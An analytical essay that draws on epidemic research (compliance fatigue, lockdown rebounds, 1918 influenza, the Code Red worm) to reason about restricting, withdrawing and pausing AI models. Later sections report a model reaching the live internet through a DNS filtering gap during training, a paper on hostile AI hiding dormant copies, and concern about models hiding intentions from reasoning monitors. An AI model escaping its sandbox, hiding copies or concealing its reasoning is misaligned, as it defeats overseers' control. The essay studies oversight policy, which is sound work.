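Some epidemic measures work well at first but weaken as people gradually stop following them, even though the rules stay the same. This compliance decay is different from leakiness, where a measure lets some infections through from its first day. During the Covid-19 pandemic, compliance with physical distancing fell substantially, while mask wearing became more common. When a company or government restricts an AI model, the amount of compliance decay to expect depends on whose cooperation the restriction needs.

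### What faded and what lasted

Surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which may be too favourable. Phone records show where people go but not how close they stand to each other. Estimates of transmission come closest to measuring what matters, but they combine the effects of behaviour with those of weather, immunity and new variants.

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, used the first two kinds of evidence. They combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with phone data from 124, and adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point in 2020. Between the first month of restrictions and the sixth, self-reported distancing fell by 15 per cent. The phone data showed a much larger decline. The initial increase in time spent at home shrank by 44 per cent, and the initial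 drop in visits to shops and places of recreation shrank by 46 per cent. When the researchers also adjusted for death rates, temperature and public interest in the virus, both figures fell to about 35 per cent.

The decline slowed over time, and 15 to 19 per cent of it was reversed late in the year. Mask wearing rose throughout, and by the eighth month it was 48 per cent above its starting level after allowing for mask rules. Some of the early rise probably reflects the end of mask shortages.

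A mask costs little and soon becomes a habit, while the burden of not seeing friends or not going to work grows. Money alone doesn't explain the pattern, since visits to shops and recreation gradually rose by 21.5 percentage points in rich countries but by 14.7 in the poorest, where people had less to fall back on. Rich countries had also cut those visits more to begin with, so there was more room for them to rise again.

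From November 2020, Italy's government moved each region between yellow, orange and red tiers of restrictions. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, tracked movement in the regions for seven months. Two weeks in the yellow tier raised movement by about 1 percentage point, and two weeks in the red tier by about 3. They concluded that adherence fell twice as fast under the strictest rules. That figure lies between the estimates from their two datasets, which were about three times as fast using Facebook's movement data and about one and a half times as fast using Google's data on time at home. A separate analysis of phone operators' records, *Mobility and Economic Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions in Italy* (2021), found a faster increase in mobility, of about 7 per cent a week while a region's restrictions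 stayed the same.

More movement doesn't always lead to more deaths, so Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, looked at deaths and the reproduction number, R, in 152 countries. Tighter rules reduced deaths significantly less once a country had spent 120 days in strict lockdown. The effect on R did not differ significantly between the early and late periods. A given fall in movement also prevented fewer deaths later on, so disobedience can't fully explain the weaker effect on deaths. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people had relaxed in ways that phone data doesn't capture, or that better testing and treatment had left fewer deaths for lockdowns to prevent. Treatment is the less likely explanation, because the study measured percentage changes in deaths, and a drug that saves a fifth of patients with or without a lockdown doesn't change the percentage of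 deaths the lockdown prevents.

Hong Kong's fourth wave, which began in late 2020, lasted at least five months, while its third had lasted about two. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue impedes mitigation of COVID-19 in Hong Kong*, combined regular telephone surveys with a transmission model. They estimated that the fourth wave would have been 14 per cent smaller without fatigue, but the uncertainty interval runs from 53 per cent larger to 81 per cent smaller. The decline in compliance is much better established than its effect on infections. Kim, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *A longitudinal study of COVID-19 preventive behavior fatigue in Hong Kong*, surveyed 403 residents in April and December 2020 and linked the drop in distancing to a belief that the disease was less severe.

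### The dispute over fatigue

People moved around more as restrictions wore on, but not necessarily because they were tired of the rules. Susan Michie, Robert West and Nigel Harvey argued in the BMJ's *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19* (2020) that low adherence had more to do with people's circumstances than with their motivation. Their best example is self-isolation. Only about 20 per cent of people with symptoms in Britain stayed at home as instructed, but the figure had been low from the start, so growing fatigue can't explain it. Many of those who went out couldn't afford to miss work or had relatives to look after. The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury wrote in the same journal in January 2021 that most people were still following most of the rules, and that the exceptions were rules people needed money or practical help to follow.

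A Dutch study gives them some support. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, while their reported adherence stayed mostly stable. But the study began nine months into the pandemic, and most of the decline had already happened by then, according to the worldwide figures.

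There is also direct evidence that weariness exists and matters. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* surveyed 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those who felt more fatigue, meaning a loss of motivation to follow the advice, reported following it less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, prompting fatigue lowered their intention to comply. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but an experiment can separate the effect of motivation from those of income and family life more easily than a survey can. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people objected to a longer lockdown much more than to a more extensive one.

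Petherick and colleagues found that adherence held up better in countries where people tend to trust each other. At worst, time at home fell 5.6 percentage points below its starting level in those countries, compared with 9.2 points elsewhere. They found no such difference for trust in institutions, although governments often prioritize protecting public confidence in themselves. The high-trust countries started with weaker adherence, so part of the reason it declined less may be that there was less of it to lose.

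The cause of falling compliance determines the remedy. If people can't afford to comply, the government can pay them. If they are worn out, it can shorten the measure or offer a break. In Britain, some people argued against early restrictions because they expected fatigue, but the evidence since then indicates that waiting was a mistake. A measure that loses half its effect in six months loses less than 3 per cent in a week, whereas a week's delay in March 2020 made the first wave roughly two to four times as large.

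### How long a fading measure holds

Suppose a measure blocks a share b₀ of transmission at first, and its effect halves every h days. After t days it blocks:

b₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The outbreak starts growing again when this falls below the threshold of 1 − 1/R. That happens after:

h × log₂(b₀ / (1 − 1/R)) days

If R is 2.5, measures have to block 60 per cent of transmission to stop the epidemic from growing. A measure that blocks 75 per cent at first and loses half its effect every 60 days drops below that level after about 19 days. It then still blocks four-fifths as much transmission as it did at first, and adherence might well look high in a survey.

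Sixty days is a pessimistic figure. If the worldwide phone data followed this curve, the effect would halve in roughly 170 to 240 days. In Italy's red tier, it would halve in about 90 days if the trend in the movement data continued in a straight line. Real adherence also levelled off after some months, so the formula exaggerates later losses. None of these figures measures transmission directly.

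The table compares a few cases. Its last column is based on the simplest standard model and the assumption that people stay infectious for five days on average.

| Blocked at the start | Effect halves every | Growth resumes after | Infections by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 days | 19 days | 50% |
| 75% | 180 days | 58 days | 12% |
| 90% | 60 days | 35 days | 9% |
| 90% | 30 days | 18 days | 29% |

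Starting at 90 per cent instead of 75 nearly doubles the time before growth resumes, provided the stricter measure fades no faster. If it fades twice as fast, as the Italian study suggests it might, growth resumes a day or two sooner than under the milder measure. The stricter measure still does more good, because it cuts infections to 29 per cent of their starting level instead of 50. Delussu and colleagues caution that their results don't count against short, strict measures, which may still be the best way to bring infections down quickly.

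An easy habit can add as much time as a much stricter rule. If masks cut transmission by 20 per cent and people keep wearing them, the fading measure has to block only half of the remaining transmission. A measure that starts by blocking 75 per cent then stays strong enough for 35 days instead of 19, the same gain as starting at 90 per cent without masks.

Renewing support also helps if the government can do it often enough. Restoring the 75 per cent measure to full strength every 19 days would keep the outbreak shrinking and halve infections in each cycle. If each renewal recovers only half of what was lost, the government has to renew support every 10 days.

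Rikani, Di Domenico and colleagues (2025), in *Resetting public adherence*, looked for such renewals in the tiered systems of Chile, Scotland, Ontario, California, Italy and South Africa. Adherence fell fastest within a single unbroken spell of restrictions. In Italy, 40 days in the yellow tier reduced time at home by about 2 percentage points. The general decline since the start of the system, measured separately, took more than 500 days to reduce it as much. Adherence often recovered when governments imposed the same tier again, and in Scotland's fifth tier and Ontario's third it rose with each repetition. In Italy and Chile, though, people complied less each time the strictest rules returned. Governments usually relaxed restrictions when infections fell and tightened them when infections rose, so some of the recovery may reflect renewed fear of the virus rather than rest from the rules.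 The outbreak can also grow during a break, which offsets part of the gain.

### Who has to comply with a restriction on a model

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, only the company itself had to comply. Users couldn't weaken the measure by ignoring it, because the model was no longer available to them. A full withdrawal of a hosted model therefore has no equivalent of people's slow return to shops and restaurants, as long as the provider keeps the model offline.

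A restriction that leaves the model running needs more people to cooperate. A reseller paid per request earns more by not asking who the customer is. A user who loses a useful tool has a reason to look for a way back in and no reason to believe their own use was dangerous. A developer can win customers while a rival's model is limited or its training is paused. All of them have a reason to break the rule from the first day until the restriction ends, even if they never tire of complying.

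A person who ignored a lockdown risked catching the virus, which is one reason people complied more when deaths were high. Someone who gets around a restriction on a model usually bears none of the risk that the restriction was meant to reduce. Fear of the hazard is therefore a weaker motive to comply, and compliance depends more on penalties, technical barriers and good substitutes.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

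Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The rest of western Europe kept access, so researchers could study how users respond to a ban by comparing Italians with their neighbours.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy's ban. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download, and the figure covers only users who listed an employer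 or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on the site didn't fall, and users without a listed organisation showed no clear change.

A year later, this study was replaced by a larger version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It added Spain and followed more than 36,000 users. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change in any systematic way, though over four working days they became about a fifth less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported problem. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long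 time to repair, or had distracted them. Models made many more mistakes in 2023 than they do now, so a similar ban today would probably hurt programmers more.

Both versions report that people quickly looked for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest. The increase averaged 21 points over the week and had largely faded by the end of it, possibly because people had found a method that worked. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent. These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, because some may have searched for a VPN without using one, and many employers block such tools on office computers.

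People took months to abandon much of their distancing, but Italians began looking for a way around this ban within one working day. One person can set up a VPN in minutes without help, so the ban was more like a rule that people could evade from the start than a lockdown they gradually stopped following. It still achieved its purpose in about four weeks, because the authority wanted to change OpenAI's conduct and the company had to comply to get its Italian market back. The same ban would have been a poor way to keep a dangerous capability from Italian users.

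### The return of GPT-4o

A provider's resolve can weaken too. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Users protested that they had lost a companion or a tool they had built their work around, and some cancelled their subscriptions. About a day later, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and a company that believed a model was dangerous would probably resist user protests for longer. But these protests came from people who liked the model's warmth, only months after OpenAI had rolled back a version of it for sycophancy. The people most at risk from this kind of harm can also be the model's strongest defenders, which rarely happens with a virus.

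OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Some users protested again, but far fewer than before, and the others had spent six months getting used to newer models. Gradual retirement suits an outdated product, but a provider whose model is helping people to attack hospitals can't wait six months for users to lose interest. It needs a good substitute ready on the day it withdraws the model.

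### What companies did with earlier promises

Restricting or pausing several companies' models often depends on voluntary commitments, and companies have a mixed record of keeping them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

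A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company protected its weights. Some firms keep their security arrangements secret for good reasons, so a company with a zero may still have protected them. The study also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether adherence was declining. The result resembles self-isolation in Britain, where adherence was low from the beginning.

A promise with a deadline is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. By March, there were twenty signatories, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks among them. The other eight had not published one, although publishing a document is one of the least demanding things a company can promise.

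The newest voluntary commitments also have deadlines. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to learn whether the auditor can examine what matters, particularly because the companies must appoint auditors a month before the standards are due. None of these steps requires a company to stop training or withdraw a model.

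### Holding a pause together

A lockdown can work despite a good deal of disobedience, as long as enough transmission stops. A joint pause on training the most capable models is more fragile, since a single leading company that keeps training them can defeat much of its purpose. Suppose six companies agree to pause and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any month, independently of the others. Each company has a 78 per cent chance of staying in for a year, but the chance that all six do is 0.98⁷², or 23 per cent.

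The decisions wouldn't be independent, because each company watches its rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must meet certain conditions first, including confirming that the risk landscape has changed and publicly disclosing what it is doing. Such a clause is understandable, since a company that is the only one to keep its safeguards may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if several companies adopt similar clauses, one company dropping its safeguards can allow all the others to relax theirs.

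A company's temptation to leave a pause depends largely on how soon the others would find out. If it secretly resumes training, it gains a head start roughly equal to the time before its rivals notice and resume too. That head start is a week or two if inspectors check the use of large data centres every week, but it could be six months if rivals learn of the training only when the company announces a new model. The auditors due under the White House accord could shorten this delay if companies let them inspect training runs and report a breach to the other signatories.

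Compliance also depends on how burdensome a measure is. During the pandemic, people kept up measures that were easy to follow, and they objected more to long restrictions than to broad ones. A company that has to stop all its business must still pay for its data centres and staff, and its investors will lose patience sooner than if it could keep selling existing models. A pause confined to the largest training runs is therefore more likely to last than a halt to all development. A short pause that companies have to renew would also let them regularly review the evidence and check that the others are still complying, though each renewal date would give them an easy opportunity to leave.

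Companies also need assurance that their restraint won't benefit a competitor. Anthropic was not obliged to join OpenAI's August pause and didn't, but it obeyed the June export order despite disagreeing with it. A legal duty on every developer in a country removes the fear of losing ground to a domestic rival, and it still applies if a company stops being convinced of the danger. It doesn't cover developers abroad, so a pause that has to include them needs either an agreement between governments or enough control over chips and data centres to make leaving difficult.

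## Lifting a restriction: harm averted or only postponed

Governments usually intend lockdowns to be temporary, and companies intend the same for many model withdrawals, so the value of either depends partly on what happens after it ends. If a measure reduces infections but leaves the conditions for an outbreak in place, infections start rising again when the measure stops, even if everyone complied until the last day.

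### How a rebound happens

Suppose a disease has an R of 2.5, and a lockdown cuts R to 0.7 when 2 per cent of people have caught the disease. Infections then fall by 30 per cent each generation, and after ten generations new infections are down by 97 per cent. But only about 5 per cent of people have had the disease by then. When the lockdown ends and people return to their old habits, R goes back to about 2.4, and infections regain their earlier level in about four generations. If a generation takes five days, the lockdown has delayed the wave by ten weeks, and the wave that follows is almost as large as it would have been without the lockdown.

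England's rebound was slower because the government lifted its restrictions in stages, starting on 11 May 2020. Knock and colleagues estimated that R had risen above 1 in every region by mid-August. People had more contact during the November lockdown than in the spring, enough to give an R of 1.05 in a population without immunity, but immunity from earlier infections reduced it to 0.88.

*Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* (Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage, 2020) compared four American states. New York kept its stay-at-home order for 68 days and still had few cases at the end of June. Florida and Texas lifted theirs after about four weeks and were reporting record numbers by then. California was too, though its order had lasted 50 days, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. New York had also had by far the largest first wave,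 which left fewer people to infect.

### Second waves in 1918

In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 American cities with good records of when measures began and ended. San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City had the most effective measures, which cut transmission by up to 30 to 50 per cent. All four had a second peak in deaths, apparently because they lifted the measures too soon, according to Scientific American's *Quick Action Slowed Spread of 1918 Flu*. CIDRAP reported that in Hatchett and colleagues' study of 17 cities, those that had kept illness and deaths low at first were at greater risk of a large second wave once they relaxed their measures, and few had kept them for more than six weeks.

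Ferguson told Scientific American that the cities were largely "just delaying the inevitable", because influenza has to infect about half the population before immunity stops its spread. The measures could still cut total deaths by 10 to 30 per cent, as he and Bootsma estimated, because an uncontrolled epidemic infects more than half. With an R of 2, each infected person passes the disease to only one other once half the population is immune, but so many people are infected by then that the disease keeps spreading as it declines and eventually reaches about 80 per cent. Epidemiologists call the extra 30 percentage points the overshoot. A temporary measure can at best prevent the overshoot, which would cut infections by 37 per cent. To do better, a city has to keep its measures until something else stops the disease.

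San Francisco shows how much the duration of restrictions mattered. Bootsma and Ferguson estimated that the city would have had 25 per cent more deaths without its measures, according to Medical Xpress (2007). If it had kept them continuously from September 1918 to May 1919, it might have cut deaths by more than 90 per cent. But that estimate only runs to May. With so few people infected, the city would still have had many susceptible people the following winter.

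The economist Robert Barro was more sceptical in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020). City governments impose more measures when more people are dying, so a simple comparison can make useful measures look harmful. Barro tried to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that influences the measures but shouldn't affect deaths in any other way. He mainly used distance from Boston, where the autumn wave began. Cities farther away had more time to prepare and imposed more measures.

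Measures clearly flattened the peak in deaths across 45 cities. In the average city, deaths in the worst week were 4.6 times the weekly average. An extra 47 days of measures (counting school closures, bans on gatherings and quarantine separately) lowered that ratio by 1.1. The same increase lowered total deaths by 0.04 per cent of the population, compared with average total deaths of 0.52 per cent, and this effect was not statistically significant.

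Barro's result conflicts less with Bootsma and Ferguson's than it seems to. His central estimate implies that the average city's measures cut total deaths by about 13 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 30 per cent cut to a 14 per cent increase, so it includes no effect and Bootsma and Ferguson's whole range. His instrumental variables were also weaker for total deaths than for the peak, and he warned that his estimates for total deaths may be unreliable.

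Barro offered two explanations. Cities may have lifted their measures too soon, since school closures and bans on gatherings lasted only 36 days on average, or the measures may mostly have delayed deaths. These explanations overlap in practice, because a measure that ends before anything else has changed mostly delays deaths.

### Starting England's lockdown and ending it

Knock and colleagues also modelled an earlier end to England's first lockdown. They estimated that lifting it two weeks sooner would have added 9,400 deaths by 2 December 2020, with a credible interval from 6,300 fewer deaths to 26,800 more. Extending it by two weeks would have prevented about as many. By either estimate, a week at the end of the lockdown would have prevented roughly a fifth as many deaths as a week at the start.

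The difference arises because infections rose much faster before the lockdown than they fell during it. Arnold and colleagues found a daily fall of 4 per cent. At that rate, two extra weeks of lockdown could lower cases by at most 43 per cent, and by then there were far fewer cases to prevent. Ending a lockdown a little early is therefore usually a smaller mistake than starting it late, as long as the government is ready to act again when cases rise.

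### When a fixed-length measure comes too early

Early action has a drawback if a government can impose a measure only once and for a limited time. The table shows an idealised case with an R of 2.5, in which a perfect measure ends nearly all current infections. Once people return to their old habits, the disease spreads again from the few cases left.

| Already infected when the measure begins | Eventually infected | Highest share infected at once |
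|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 89% | 23% |
| 10% | 87% | 18% |
| 20% | 84% | 12% |
| 30% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 69% | 22% |
| 60% | 60% | 23% |

A measure that begins with the first few cases only delays the epidemic. Waiting until 20 per cent of people have been infected nearly halves the peak by splitting one large wave into two smaller ones. Waiting until 60 per cent have been infected leads to the fewest infections overall, because enough people are then immune to prevent a rebound, but it does not lower the peak.

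Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller found the same pattern with a less perfect measure in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*. They gave the example of schools that shut after their first infection in the 2009 influenza pandemic and reopened with almost as many pupils able to catch the disease as before. They concluded that holding the measure in reserve makes sense only if no vaccine or better treatment is coming, and that a government expecting one should still act early, because delaying infections gives people a chance to avoid or survive them.

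Barro's data contain a hint of the same effect. Among cities with the same total length of measures, those that delayed them by a week tended to have a slightly lower peak relative to the average, probably because the measures then covered more of the worst weeks. They didn't tend to have fewer deaths overall.

Trying to time a measure perfectly is risky, however. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) calculated the best possible 28-day measure for a disease resembling Covid-19, with an R of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days. It cut the peak from about 30 per cent of the population infected at once to under 15 per cent. Starting it a week late left the peak barely lower than with no measure at all. Starting it a week early was also harmful, but less so, because the larger peak came after the measure, which gave policymakers time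 to respond. They recommended measures that are strong, early and ideally sustained. In their model, adding a mild permanent measure that cut R by a quarter also reduced the harm from mistiming the stronger one.

### Whether later arrival saved lives

Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, tested whether delay by itself reduces deaths, using the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009. Countries with half as much international travel before a pandemic had their first cases one or two weeks later, but their final death rates were not detectably lower. In 1918, later arrival was associated with more deaths in some comparisons.

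The standard model predicts this, because a later first case doesn't change R. The delay matters only if something else changes in the meantime. In a summary for Think Global Health, Clemens and Ginn wrote that a delay could save lives if a country used it to develop containment or treatment. One or two weeks is too short for much of that, so their result is weak evidence about longer delays. They also studied permanent differences in travel, not emergency border closures.

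Australia delayed the 1918 influenza for longer, keeping it out until early 1919 through strict maritime quarantine. According to Barro, 0.3 per cent of the population died of it by 1920, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent in 48 countries. New Zealand lost 0.7 per cent. One country's record can't establish why its death rate was lower, but it does show that a long delay doesn't have to end in an equally deadly wave.

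### What has to change while a model is offline

If a developer restores a withdrawn model and nothing else has changed, the people who were misusing it can start again. The withdrawal may have prevented harm or only postponed it, depending on what limits the attackers. If a fraudster can defraud ten people a day and never runs out of victims, an 18-day withdrawal permanently prevents 180 frauds. If attackers are instead working through a limited list of vulnerable computer systems, they will attack the same systems 18 days later unless the owners fix them first.

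Suppose 1,000 systems have a flaw that a model can exploit, and attackers break into ten a day. Owners keep repairing the remaining systems whether or not the model is available.

| Repair rate | Break-ins without a withdrawal | Break-ins after an 18-day withdrawal | Averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2% a day | 549 | 437 | 112 |
| 5% a day | 358 | 222 | 136 |
| 10% a day | 240 | 98 | 142 |

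The withdrawal averts no break-ins if nobody repairs any flaws. If defenders need the model for repairs, and repairs slow from 5 to 1 per cent a day while it is offline, the withdrawal averts about 30 break-ins instead of 136. This is why it mattered that the June 2026 order took Mythos 5 away from the people using it to find and fix flaws.

The finding that a measure can come too early applies only partly to AI models. Early lockdowns are wasteful in epidemic models because people become immune by catching the disease, which a lockdown prevents. A software owner can install a repair without first suffering an attack, so an AI developer has no reason to let misuse build up before acting. But a withdrawal of fixed length can still end before the repair is ready, so the developer should base the length of the withdrawal on how long the repair takes.

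The same rule applies more strictly if an AI system itself is acting outside human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Lifting containment before neutralisation would bring back the original threat, and could make it worse, because a hostile system might have hidden dormant copies on other devices in the meantime.

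### What changed during Fable 5's absence and OpenAI's pauses

During Fable 5's 18 days offline, Anthropic trained the new classifier and drafted its scale for rating jailbreaks. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It began setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and prepared a programme through which outside researchers could submit new jailbreaks.

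Most of this could have happened with the model online. A developer can train a new classifier and draft a rating scale while customers use the model with the old classifier. The outage was necessary only if the technique was dangerous in the meantime, which Anthropic's comparison with weaker models makes unlikely. The order probably made the company and the government work faster, and the new reporting channels may help with a more serious jailbreak, but there is little sign that the outage itself prevented attacks.

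OpenAI's first pause in 2026 had a clearer purpose, which was to repair the environment in which its models trained. OpenAI says it spent the two weeks strengthening its research environments, testing them with attacks and extending its monitoring. Work then resumed in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety research. The company held back its largest run while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones.

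The breach of 20 September showed that the repairs were incomplete. The model was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet through a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. Either the August repairs missed the gap or a later change created it. The first pause was still useful, because the new monitoring caught the breach quickly.

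OpenAI said it would end its second pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Three weeks after the pause ended, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. That is a sustained measure of the kind Morris and colleagues recommend. But the September run was already supposed to be offline, so the new rule will help only if the technical barriers work.

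### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

Critics of longer training pauses argue that a pause can make the next advance more abrupt. Companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, so developers can train a much larger model than before as soon as it ends. People in the field call this unused capacity an overhang. By contrast, the second wave in an ordinary epidemic rebound grows no faster than the first if the disease and people's habits are the same.

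Suppose the effective size of the largest training run, counting both chips and better methods, grows by a factor of g each year. A pause lasts T years, and a share a of the usual growth, measured in doublings, continues during it. Then:

jump when the pause ends = g^(aT)

lasting delay = (1 − a) × T years

If g is 4, the results are:

| Pause | Share of growth that continues | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
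|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | All | 1.05 times | None |
| 6 months | All | 2 times | None |
| 1 year | All | 4 times | None |
| 1 year | Half | 2 times | 6 months |
| 1 year | None | None | 1 year |

The argument hardly matters for a two-week pause like OpenAI's, but it matters a great deal for a one-year pause, where the main disagreement is over the value of a. A long pause that investors believe in should reduce chip orders, because companies buy chips expecting to earn money from them. But companies can also use chips to serve existing models, and they order many years ahead. New methods would probably arrive more slowly if researchers couldn't test them at full scale, though they could still run many smaller experiments. It is therefore unrealistic to set a to zero for a pause that covers only the largest runs, or to one for a long pause.

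Even if all the growth continues, the pause gives defenders more time to prepare. A model that would have appeared in the first month appears after a year, and one that would have appeared in the eleventh month appears a month late. But society loses the chance to learn from the models in between. A sudden fourfold increase could bring several new dangers at once, while four smaller steps would let developers discover them one at a time.

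Supporters of a pause can answer that developers don't have to use the whole overhang at once. After the pause, a rule could limit developers to at most doubling the size of their largest run every three months, with tests between the steps. OpenAI did something similar in August when it put off its largest run until after smaller ones. Competing companies would be tempted to skip steps, so the limit would need enforcement, as the pause did.

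Safety research also accumulates during a pause. Critics reply that researchers learn most from the newest models, so a pause slows their work too. This objection is stronger against a pause of several years than against one of a few months. OpenAI's existing models had already done things that its tests had missed, so its safety staff had plenty to study without a larger model. A long pause needs a research programme that can use the time, just as an early lockdown needs a vaccine in development.

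### Conditions for lifting

The decision to lift a restriction depends first on whether the danger was real. If it wasn't, or if other available models give attackers the same help, access to the model should resume immediately.

If the danger was real, people who didn't build the repair should try to defeat it. They should try to reproduce the original fault and then try variations, since a repair that blocks only the reported wording leaves the cause in place. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's new safeguards are an example of outside checking, although a developer and a government that both want to end a dispute may be too easily satisfied.

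When the danger comes from unrepaired software elsewhere, waiting becomes less useful as repairs progress. At a repair rate of 5 per cent a day, owners fix 295 of the 1,000 systems in the first week of a withdrawal but only 103 in the fourth. At some point, the loss to users from another week offline outweighs the benefit of the remaining repairs. The developer or regulator can choose that point in advance and publish the share of systems that owners must have repaired by then.

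The model should then return first to a small share of users. If no serious incident occurs in n conversations, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below one per million, it needs about three million conversations without an incident, or six million if its monitoring catches only half of incidents. A service with 100 million conversations a day could collect six million in six days by opening the model to 1 per cent of its traffic. Each stage also has to last longer than incidents take to come to light, just as a health ministry can't judge a relaxed rule until the resulting infections show up in tests.

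A trial with random users that finds no problems is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers may not be among the first users or may wait until the model is fully available. The developer therefore has to keep testing the safeguards with its own skilled attackers during every stage.

The monitoring also needs to be tested. Fortune (2026) pointed out that a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors examine among other things, doesn't always reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. A developer can test its monitors by planting known violations and counting how many they catch.

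Before the first stage begins, the developer should also decide what would make it withdraw the model again and who can give the order. Anthropic brought Mythos 5 back in stages but made Fable 5 available worldwide on its own services in a single day. In its announcement, Anthropic set no level of misuse at which it would switch the model off again. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for stopping training runs is more useful, because staff don't have to debate the standard during an emergency. Some restrictions, such as limits on new accounts, can stay in place for a few weeks after the last stage. They slow any renewed misuse and, like the mild permanent measure that Morris and colleagues modelled, make a timing mistake less serious.

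## Software that does spread like an infection

Most misuse of AI models doesn't spread by itself, but a computer worm does. The program copies itself from machine to machine, and each new copy looks for more machines to infect. Epidemic equations describe worms well, and they may also fit a few interactions between AI systems.

### Code Red's growth curve

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had released a patch for on 26 June. Each infected computer tried about 11 random internet addresses a second, and every vulnerable computer it reached began doing the same.

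Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked the worm by recording its attempts to reach addresses that no machine was using. Infections grew exponentially for about five and a half hours, peaked at more than 2,000 a minute, and slowed as the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. The standard model predicts this S-shaped curve:

new infections per hour = β × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number that were vulnerable at the start, and β is the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one finds per hour early on. While I is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is exponential. The real count departed from the curve late in the day, partly because people repaired or disconnected some machines and partly because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight.

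A version that appeared a week earlier had spread slowly. All its copies tried the same addresses in the same order, so they mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. The later version exploited the same flaw in the same set of machines. Its only change was that each infected machine tried different random addresses, and that change caused an epidemic.

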